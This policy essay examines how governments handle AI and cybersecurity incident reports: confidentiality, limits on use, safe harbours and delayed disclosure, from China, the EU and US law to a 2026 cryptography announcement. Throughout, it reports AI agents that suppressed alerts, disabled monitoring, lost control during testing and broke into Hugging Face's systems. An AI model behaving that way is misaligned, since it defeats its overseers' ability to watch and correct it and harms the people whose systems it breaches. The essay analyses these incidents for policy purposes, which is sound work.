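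China's rules on reporting security flaws are the usual example. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rules restrict publishing flaws before a fix is ready and forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that information from the industry ministry's database reached bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

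Microsoft argued in 2022 that the rules were probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The timing supports this, but it is weak evidence on its own, since the hackers may have become better at finding flaws themselves. There is clearer evidence that the authorities want to hear about flaws early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, to the volunteers who maintained it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

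#### The European compromise

The European Union also makes manufacturers report flaws before they have fixed them. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer that learns hackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

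During negotiations over the law in 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would give many government agencies a live list of unpatched flaws. They feared governments would use the list for surveillance and hackers would try to steal it. They asked legislators to ban the use of reported flaws for intelligence or offensive purposes. The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but allows the national team that first receives a notification to delay passing it to its counterparts for good security reasons.

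The European duty is narrower than China's because it applies only to flaws that someone is already exploiting. Keeping such a flaw secret protects the attacker as well as the public. The Act refers to exploitation by a "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems during a test is one. The hospital's software supplier would do best to report the flaw anyway. The AI developer has no duty under this provision, because the flaw is in someone else's product.

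#### The American review

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the software flaws it knows about or keep them secret. The White House published the current charter for the process in 2017. An agency with a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a board that includes intelligence, law-enforcement and civilian departments. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. Members weigh the flaw's value for spying or police work against the danger to the software's users, then decide whether to tell the supplier.

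The charter gives agencies five working days to say whether they have an interest in a flaw, then allows time for discussion and a decision by the board. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency should tell the supplier within seven working days where possible. The process can take several weeks even when everyone meets the deadlines. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI went directly to the supplier of the software its agents had exploited, so the supplier released fixes within about a week of OpenAI's public announcement.

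Outsiders cannot judge the process well because the number of flaws the government keeps is secret. An unclassified report to Congress stated that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, including ten they had previously decided to keep. The board therefore does reverse some of its decisions, but without the total, outsiders cannot work out what share of flaws the government discloses.

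The worst known failure predates the charter. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and told the company only after losing control of the hacking tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and an unidentified group published the tool in April. In May, criminals or spies used it in the WannaCry attack, which disabled computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

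It is also unclear whether the process covers weaknesses in AI models. Michael's system is meant to collect jailbreaks, but the charter was written for hardware and software flaws and excludes some misuse of a product's existing features. An agency could argue that a jailbreak is such misuse, and then keep a method for defeating a popular model's safeguards without any board reviewing the decision.

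#### How strong is the objection?

Defenders of reporting have good reason to want the details early, because the government runs much of the same software as everyone else and cannot protect itself from a flaw it does not know about. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, reports that officials worry they know too little about growing threats. Defenders can also argue that the NSA finds plenty of flaws on its own, so a few AI incident reports would add little to its collection.

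That second reply is only partly reassuring. If reports add little to what the NSA can already attack, the NSA gives up little by agreeing not to use them for attacks. The reply is also weaker for AI incidents than for ordinary bug reports, because an AI agent may find several new flaws at once and show how to combine them.

Keeping a flaw secret is safest when nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 gave different estimates of how often others find the same flaw. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied about 200 secret hacking tools and estimated that outsiders would discover 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined a much larger set of flaws in browsers and other software and estimated 15% to 20%.

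Even the lower estimate implies a substantial chance that someone will rediscover at least one flaw in a group. If each of the eight flaws credited to OpenAI's agents had a 5.7% chance of rediscovery within a year, independently of the others, the chance that someone would find at least one would be 1 − 0.943⁸, or about 37%. At 15% each, it would be about 73%. Both studies are from before AI models could search for flaws on a large scale, so the true figures are probably higher now.

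A recent case gives the defenders some support. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government first. The NSA urged agencies and companies to switch to newer methods at once and reportedly asked AI companies to pause their codebreaking research, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*. The NSA's public advice was defensive, but the case cannot settle the matter, because an agency that also planned to use the weaknesses would have no reason to disclose that plan.

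The most practical protection is for the developer to tell the software supplier no later than it tells the government. Agencies would still have a few days to exploit the flaw, but they could not extend that period by keeping the flaw secret. SB 53's reporting section does not require developers to contact suppliers. Michael's system could add one line to the report form asking developers to confirm that they have done so.

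## Limits on how agencies may use a report

Confidentiality rules determine who may read an incident report, and a *use restriction* limits what those readers may do with it, for example by stopping them from using it as grounds for a fine. A report that stays secret can still hurt the company that filed it. California's SB 53 keeps incident reports from journalists, but the state's attorney general may read one and sue the developer over what it describes.

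An American company needs a statute to stop agencies from using its report as evidence against it. The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give evidence that might incriminate them, but corporations have no such right.

A weak statutory protection keeps the report itself out of court but lets officials use it to find other evidence, while a stronger one bars that use too. The strongest, a *safe harbour*, exempts a company from penalties for the incident if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting promptly.

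### The federal law on cyberattacks

The fullest American model is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency sent the rule to the White House budget office on 1 October 2026, giving companies a last chance to object (Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*). The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), and there was no news of its release by early December. A hospital that an AI agent broke into in February 2027 would have to report under CIRCIA only if the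 rule was in force by then.

Congress has already enacted protections for reports to CISA in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. The reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and from every state and local public-records law. Filing a report does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential.

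Federal officials may use a report only for five purposes:

- cybersecurity
- identifying a cyber threat or a security flaw
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- protecting a child from a serious threat
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting a crime that arises from the reported incident, or certain other crimes such as espionage and identity theft

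CIRCIA's list of permitted uses does not include breaking into foreign networks. This partly addresses the fear that intelligence agencies will exploit the flaws companies report, though an agency might argue that because "identifying" a flaw is permitted, it is free to decide what to do next.

Checking whether the company obeyed its regulator is not on the list either, and CIRCIA bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information obtained "solely" through a report to CISA to regulate or penalise the company. Because of the word "solely", the ban does not apply if a newspaper reveals the hospital breach or the regulator gets the same facts by demanding the company's logs. It is less clear whether a regulator may demand the logs when the report was its only reason to suspect anything.

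The ban has an exception for regulators that let companies meet a separate reporting duty by filing with CISA. Without it, a regulator that agreed to share a single form would lose the use of information it could otherwise have demanded. The exception could surprise AI developers, because if Cal OES accepted CIRCIA reports in place of its own, California could probably use them for enforcement.

Courts and regulators may not admit a report as evidence or order a company to produce it. The same protection covers drafts and notes that the company made solely to prepare the report, but not logs, emails or engineers' messages. No one can sue a company merely for filing a required report, although victims can still sue over the incident.

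Under CIRCIA, prosecutors may use a report to investigate a crime but may not show it to a jury. In an ordinary hack, this poses little risk to the company that files the report, because the suspect is someone else. When a developer's own AI agent does the hacking, the developer filing the report may be the suspect. Congress designed CIRCIA for victims, and it is easier to justify protecting a victim who comes forward than the company responsible.

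The restrictions still apply when CISA shares a report with other federal agencies. An agency that receives a cyber incident report from a company must send it to CISA within 24 hours, and CISA must honour any stricter protections that the agency owed the company.

If CISA suspects that a company has not reported an incident, it can ask the company for information, and the U.S. Code protects the reply as though the company had reported on its own. But if the company ignores the request, CISA can issue a subpoena and may give the information it obtains to prosecutors and regulators to use against the company.

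### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical details of attacks, such as a malicious internet address or the way an intruder exploited a flaw. The information is exempt from federal and state records requests, and sharing it does not waive privilege. The act also shields companies from lawsuits over the sharing, and from antitrust claims when competitors share with one another. Governments may not use the information to regulate a company's "lawful activity".

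An AI developer could use the 2015 law to warn others about the flaws its agents had exploited. The law would not cover the developer's explanation of why its test environment failed or why its staff took days to notice. Lawyers would most want to withhold that explanation, even though it is the part investigators most need.

The law was in force on 8 December 2026 but due to expire at the end of 11 December. Congress had moved the expiry date from 30 September in a temporary spending bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced another bill, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The law has lapsed several times in two years (Matishak, 2026). Industry groups want an extension to 2035, but Senator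 Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee until the new Congress, insists that any long-term renewal include a free speech provision (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

Even if the law lapsed, it would still protect information that companies had already shared. But companies cannot be sure that it will protect information they share in the future.

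### What the AI laws leave out

The AI laws copied the secrecy of these federal statutes and almost none of the limits on use.

| Protection | CIRCIA | 2015 law | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No blanket exemption |
| Closed list of permitted uses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on using reports for regulatory enforcement | Yes, with an exception | Yes, for lawful activity | No | No |
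| Privilege and trade secrets preserved | Yes | Yes | No express rule | Trade secrets only |
| Report barred from court | Yes | No | No | No |
| No lawsuits over the act of sharing | Yes, for required reports | Yes | No | No |

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. Suppose a developer reports that an AI agent caused a death while the monitoring promised in the framework was switched off. The report would help establish the violation. SB 53 also penalises failure to report, so the developer has to file a report, but the four fields on the form let it omit that the monitoring was off.

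SB 53 also does not protect reports from disclosure in private lawsuits. Its public-records exemption covers only the copy that the government holds, so a victim's family who sued could ask the court to order the developer to hand over its own copy. CIRCIA forbids such orders for reports made to CISA.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lists effective investigations among the interests that confidentiality should protect, which suggests that its drafters expected the Commission to use reports for enforcement. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must take account of commitments made under the code of practice when it sets the amount, so prompt reporting might lower the fine. Companies also have a limited right against self-incrimination in EU law. Under *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Commission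 can demand facts and documents but not an admission that the company broke the law. A provider might invoke that right if the Commission pressed it to concede fault in a root-cause analysis.

EU aviation law gives stronger protection. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers and airlines to report safety occurrences. Subject to national criminal law, it bars member states from bringing proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only because someone reported it. The protection does not cover people who acted wilfully or with serious disregard for an obvious risk.

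### The argument for encouraging candour

Supporters of use restrictions argue from three premises:

1. Fear of penalties makes people report less, or less frankly.
2. Use restrictions reduce that fear.
3. The extra information improves safety by more than the lost enforcement harms it.

#### Fear of penalties

Denmark's experience supports the first premise. Until 2001, air traffic controllers who reported letting two aircraft get too close risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports. Parliament then made reporting compulsory, confidential and largely free from punishment. Peter Nørbjerg wrote in 2003 that the air traffic service received 980 reports in the scheme's first year, up from 15 the year before.

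That figure overstates the change, since many of the new reports concerned minor events. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other roughly tripled, to about 40 or 50. Parliament also made several changes at once. It protected controllers from punishment and from the press, and it introduced a penalty for failing to report. It is therefore impossible to tell from the Danish numbers how much of the effect came from the use restriction and how much from secrecy.

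A promise not to fine companies would remove only some of their reasons for not reporting incidents. When the FBI infiltrated the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, it found that only about 20% of the gang's victims had reported the attacks to law enforcement. Some of the rest may have feared regulators, but others probably feared how customers would react or saw little point in calling the police.

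#### Whether restrictions reduce the fear

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a reporting scheme that promised pilots limited immunity. It attracted few reports, because pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences.

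In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting their safety reports from the FAA. NASA staff remove names before passing anything on, and the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The scheme has since received more than two million reports. Pilots evidently cared who received their reports as well as how the rules protected them, so a safe harbour administered by an attorney general might achieve little.

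There is also evidence about companies. In a 2008 paper, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied an American programme that reduces penalties for firms that disclose their own environmental violations. They found that industrial facilities were more likely to disclose violations if promised immunity from prosecution, which supports the second premise. Facilities were also more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or other enforcement action. Leniency seems to work best on companies that expect to get caught, so a government that offered AI developers a safe harbour but did little to detect incidents itself would probably receive fewer reports than it hoped.

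#### Safety gains and lost enforcement

The third premise has the least evidence. Two million reports to NASA show that pilots use the scheme, but nobody can calculate from them how many crashes it prevented, because voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong.

From 2007, workers at several American railway sites could report near-misses without being disciplined. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics initially collected the reports under a federal law that allows it to use confidential data only for statistics. An official who discloses such data can go to prison for up to five years. A Federal Railroad Administration evaluation published in 2013 found that one site moved 31% more rail cars between incidents after joining. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single site that chose to take part, and better relations between workers and managers may explain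 some of it.

In a 2011 follow-up to their environmental research, Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected companies less often after the companies disclosed violations, and that the companies' compliance and environmental performance still improved. This is the best evidence that a regulator can give up some enforcement without making things worse. However, it concerns routine pollution rules, and inspectors know much better what compliance with those rules looks like than anyone does for frontier AI.

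Statistical confidentiality also prevents statisticians from telling a regulator which company is about to have an accident. From 2016, the United States required offshore oil companies to report failures of the equipment that prevents blowouts and let them send the reports to the statistics bureau. In 2023, the safety regulator changed its rules to require companies to report to it directly. A similar system for AI would also have difficulty keeping developers anonymous because there are so few of them.

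### Does the evidence apply to mandatory reports?

Most of the aviation and rail evidence concerns individuals who report voluntarily. The AI laws instead require companies to report, and companies have lawyers to help them limit what they disclose. The law can make a company file a report, but an official who doesn't know what happened cannot easily tell whether the report is complete. The main benefit of a use restriction in a mandatory scheme would therefore be longer and franker reports. Studies that only count reports don't measure length or candor.

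Denmark's scheme and the European aviation rules show that a legislature can require reports and restrict their use in the same law. The requirement and the restriction may even reinforce each other, because employees who want to be frank can tell their managers that failing to report is illegal and that an honest report carries fairly little risk.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the two systems cover different types of events. American aviation's protections mostly cover near-misses and honest mistakes, and NASA's scheme excludes accidents and crimes. The state AI laws mostly require reports of actual harm, not near-misses. Aviation's record is therefore poor support for protecting a developer whose model has caused a death, though it is much better support for protecting reports of an agent that escaped its test environment and did no damage.

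### Safe harbours and negligence

In its September 2026 brief, GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. It also recommends requiring developers to report near-misses and plan fixes for failures, with follow-up to confirm that the fixes were made. Together, these measures would be closer to aviation's approach than adding only a safe harbour to the present state laws.

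An obvious objection to such limits is that a careless company could report a violation and then continue it. This has happened in aviation. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 of its aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure under a programme that spares airlines a fine if they disclose a violation and fix it at once. Southwest kept flying the uninspected aircraft for more than a week, on 1,451 flights, and inspections later found cracks in six of the aircraft. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty only after two of its inspectors took their concerns to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

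The programme's rules were sound as written, since they required the airline to stop the violation immediately. They failed because the official applying them was too close to the airline. A safe harbour for AI developers would carry the same risk, particularly since the public cannot see the reports and could not tell when an official had been too lenient.

Defenders of these limits can reduce the harm to enforcement by excluding reckless conduct and by protecting only reports that arrive before anyone else finds out about the incident. If officials would never have heard about an incident without the report, they lose no realistic chance of imposing a penalty by forgiving it. A report that arrives after the victim has called the police need not be protected, because officials already know about the incident.

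A regulator also doesn't have to forgive the whole penalty, because a discount can be enough, as the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994. Suppose a violation carries a $1 million fine and a developer has a 20% chance of getting caught. Its expected fine is $200,000, so it would save money by reporting itself if that reduced the fine to $190,000. The developer would have almost the same incentive to avoid the violation as before, and the regulator would hear about every case. The calculation leaves out private lawsuits and bad publicity, which may worry a large developer more than the fine, but it still suggests that regulators don't need to offer full immunity.

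Federal officials are already promising leniency without a statute to back it. In a 7 December memo on cyber threats, the White House told regulators to "immediately review" their policies, Geller reported. A memo can influence federal agencies, but it cannot stop California or a private plaintiff from suing. Developers may also be wary of reporting because the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which sues companies for deceiving consumers, helps lead the White House task force that wants their reports.

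A pilot would be most informative if it measured how much detail developers provided. The agency could offer the safe harbour for near-misses only and compare the reports with the developers' own logs. Without such a check, an increase in reports might reflect more incidents, and a decrease might reflect fewer incidents or more concealment.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, mainly over the Hugging Face breach. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring. The claims rest on the state's general unfair competition and nuisance laws, so they do not depend on SB 53.

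OpenAI's own statements feature prominently in California's lawsuit against the company. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a research report it published a month later, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that admission became public within weeks. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

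A competitor's lawyers could read the case as a warning against disclosure or against concealment. A supporter of safe harbours could reasonably conclude that companies will publish less in future. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, alleging that it answered subpoenas with already public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had been transparent and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

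No mandatory incident report is known to have played any part in the complaint. Cal OES required none for the Hugging Face breach, and the complaint's introduction does not mention any report under SB 53. It is not public whether OpenAI has reported another incident to Cal OES, or whether Bonta's lawyers have read such a report.

Protections like CIRCIA's would have made little difference. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so the state did not learn of it solely through a report, and the subpoenas asked for OpenAI's underlying records. Only a safe harbour from liability for the incident itself could have blocked the suit, and it would have had to cover the attorney general's enforcement of laws much older than SB 53.

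Companies cannot easily weigh the risk of disclosure when the possible cost ranges from modest to very large. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control once, the penalties would total $400,000. Courts sometimes count each misled customer instead, which could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

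Restrictions on how agencies use a report would not apply to private plaintiffs. Four days before the state sued, advocacy groups including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws on press coverage of incidents such as the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, so the groups did not need a confidential report.

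### The European Commission's inquiries

Europe is a more direct test because OpenAI did report there, first on the Hugging Face breach and later on the German wiki. The Commission wanted more information both times and opened an investigation after the first report.

The Commission complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little, so this doesn't show that reporting itself invites trouble. A company that expects scrutiny for a report with too little detail has a reason to write a more detailed one, provided that the extra detail doesn't lead to a larger fine.

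The Commission has not published either report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI left out facts it knew or had not yet discovered them. They also cannot tell how much the notification contributed to the first inquiry, since the breach was international news by late July and the AI Office could have asked about it anyway. A fine for an incomplete report would encourage other developers to be candid, but a fine based on what OpenAI admitted in its report would encourage them to admit less.

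## Delaying public disclosure for security reasons

In a *delay*, a company or authority withholds information until a set date or event, such as the release of a patch. The European Commission could still publish OpenAI's incident reports after its inquiries close, which would be a delay. California's exemption for incident reports never expires, so it permits permanent secrecy. A company may also say nothing because it has not noticed an incident or wants to finish investigating it. Outsiders can mistake this slow reporting for a security delay, but nobody has decided that withholding the information protects anyone.

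### The US securities rule

The most detailed American procedure for delay applies to publicly traded companies. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023 requires them to announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They must decide this "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

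The Attorney General can postpone the announcement for up to 30 days by determining that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifying the SEC in writing. The Attorney General can add up to 30 more days if the risk continues and, in extraordinary circumstances, a final 60, but only for national security. After that, the company needs a special order from the SEC to delay further.

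Companies usually apply for a delay through the FBI. Under the Justice Department's guidelines, the decision depends on whether the announcement would be dangerous, not whether the incident was. A delay might be justified if the hackers used a method with no well-known fix, or if the announcement would warn them of a coming police operation. Because the announcement can already leave out technical details that would impede the company's response, a company needs a delay only when revealing the incident at all would do harm.

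At least two companies have said they used the procedure. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T announced the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it. The department did not publish its reasons, but Bloomberg later reported that the FBI feared the records could link its agents to confidential informants.

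F5, which makes networking equipment, learned on 9 August 2025 that a foreign government's hackers had stolen source code and details of flaws it had not yet fixed. It announced the theft on 15 October and released updates the same day. The delay could keep other hackers from learning that there were flaws to look for, but the thieves already had the information, and F5's customers spent those 67 days running the software without knowing that a foreign government might know its weaknesses.

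The Justice Department approved F5's delay only on 12 September, about halfway through that period. The four-day deadline starts when a company decides that an incident is material, so the company can stay silent for weeks before it needs permission to delay.

The delay provision had not changed when F5 used it. Five banking groups had petitioned the SEC that May to repeal the announcement requirement, which would also make the delay provision unnecessary. They argued, among other things, that the delay procedure was too narrow and complicated.

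A publicly traded AI developer could use the procedure to delay disclosing the theft of its model weights. The procedure would be less useful to the developer if its AI agent broke into another company, because the rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or information. The victim, if publicly traded, might have to disclose the incident instead.

The AI incident laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have no equivalent to the SEC's procedure. They do not require anyone to publish an account of each incident, so there is no announcement to delay. The state agencies also do not have to publish the dangerous details they leave out of their yearly summaries, even once the danger has passed. A legislature that wanted to copy the SEC's procedure would first have to require publication, which would make AI incidents more public than they are now.

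### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers delay publication through a private arrangement called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Someone who finds a software flaw tells the supplier and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline, whichever comes first. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives suppliers 90 days. If the supplier fixes the flaw in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days. Publication is the default, and no government official has to approve it or the delay.

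A disclosure deadline pushes the supplier to fix a flaw it might otherwise leave for later. A 2010 study by Ashish Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure made a supplier nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported that suppliers had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it sent them under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. The deadline probably helped, though suppliers were also getting better at releasing updates.

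Once a flaw is announced, its details are hard to keep secret for long. In July 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky and several large suppliers announced a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. They released patches that day and asked other experts not to speculate about the details for about a month. Another researcher guessed the details within two weeks, a security firm accidentally confirmed them, and working attack tools followed within days. Many networks were still unpatched, but they would have been worse off if the guess had come before the patch existed.

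For ordinary software flaws, AI developers can follow the same procedure, as OpenAI did with the flaws its agents exploited in the Hugging Face breach. For other contents of an incident report, there is no obvious point at which secrecy should end. No supplier can patch a stolen copy of a model, and a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave a slight variation of it working. In those cases, setting a fixed date to review the secrecy makes more sense than waiting for a fix.

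### When secrecy buys time

Delaying disclosure protects people only if the withheld detail would help an attacker who does not already have it. Defenders must also be able to use the time, and the delay must end before someone else is likely to find the same detail.

Publication can help attackers. In a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. Secrecy had kept most criminals away, but the attackers who found the flaws first had been using them undisturbed for an average of 312 days. The study covers only flaws that someone was already exploiting, so it cannot show how often attackers know about a flaw that defenders are keeping secret.

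Patches also reveal the flaws they fix, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program. In a 2006 study of attacks on decoy computers, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that patching a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. The security firm Mandiant estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Withholding technical details for a month after a patch therefore protects users who are slow to install it less than it once did.

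Delaying public disclosure gives defenders time to act only if they know about the problem. If only a developer and an intelligence agency know about a flaw in hospital software, the hospitals cannot use the delay to protect themselves. Warning the hospitals privately would make the delay more useful, though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

The risk of rediscovery increases with the length of the delay. At a constant rate, Herr, Schneier and Morris's lower estimate of 15% a year gives a chance of about 4% over 90 days and 48% over four years. So there is a good case for keeping most flaws secret while a supplier writes a patch. The case for keeping them secret for years is weaker, and AI has probably weakened it further by making rediscovery more likely.

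### The cryptography announcement

The largest test of delayed disclosure so far began in the summer of 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This stayed secret for months, and rumours then spread that AI companies were withholding discoveries. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traces much of the early talk to a misreading of predictions by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

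On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

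The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use, but refused to say which. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the centre had learned of the private company's finding from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

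Three days after the American warning, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

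#### What the public made of it

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a "messy and confusing" process in which online speculation filled the gaps left by the partial disclosure. Some people feared that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects a large number of websites, told users to assume that two common methods were affected, including one that Bitcoin uses to sign transactions, according to Euronews' *Bitcoin sinks to two-year low after NSA warning on AI and cryptography* (2026).

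Bitcoin fell by almost 14% on 3 December before recovering slightly, and the S&P 500 opened 0.6% lower, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). By early on 5 December, shortly before the companies' statement, Bitcoin was below $41,000, about half its price on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

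The warning did not cause all of that fall. The prices in the two reports imply that Bitcoin dropped from roughly $82,000 to $59,000 before trading on 3 December, which is more than half of the month's loss. The later losses also do not show that withholding the algorithms' names was a mistake. Naming them would have spared Bitcoin's owners a needless panic if the weaknesses do not affect it, but might have caused a bigger panic if they do.

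The official advice also contained clues. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, without saying that any of them had weakened. The agency suggested a larger version of RSA, a widely used method, as a stopgap, so a careful reader could infer that the discovery had not broken that version. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times then reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common smaller version. These reassurances calm most readers, but attackers can also use them to rule out lines of attack.

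#### Was the delay justified?

The methods deserved to be kept secret in the short term because they concern cryptography that people depend on. Defenders could also act without them, since the remedy for any of the older algorithms is to move to post-quantum standards, whose mathematics does not share the weaknesses. Naming the affected algorithms would still help a company with limited money decide which systems to move first.

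It is less certain that attackers lack the information. The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. Two companies also made separate discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that a third group could make one.

Before 2 December, most defenders could not use the delay because they did not know about it. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. Since then, defenders have known what to do, but doing it takes years. A June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2030 to protect how their most important systems exchange encryption keys, and until 2035 to finish. Britain has not changed its end-of-2030 target for its highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional".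 NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations that cryptography is developing faster than they are used to and that their plans must keep pace.

Anyone who recorded an encrypted message in 2025 can keep trying to decrypt it, even if its sender has since switched to new encryption methods. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Old diplomatic or medical messages may stay sensitive for decades, which is a reason to withhold methods of breaking the old encryption even after most organisations have stopped using it. A delay in disclosure that was meant to be temporary could therefore become permanent.

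The companies' statement sets no date or condition for publishing the methods, and their 2027 target covers only their own systems. They are therefore withholding the findings indefinitely, even if they intend to publish them eventually. Anthropic, OpenAI and the government could agree to name the algorithms once a set share of important systems has moved off them, and to review the secrecy every six months until then. The companies could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding now. This would reveal nothing about the methods, but outsiders could use it once the findings were public to check what the companies had known and when.

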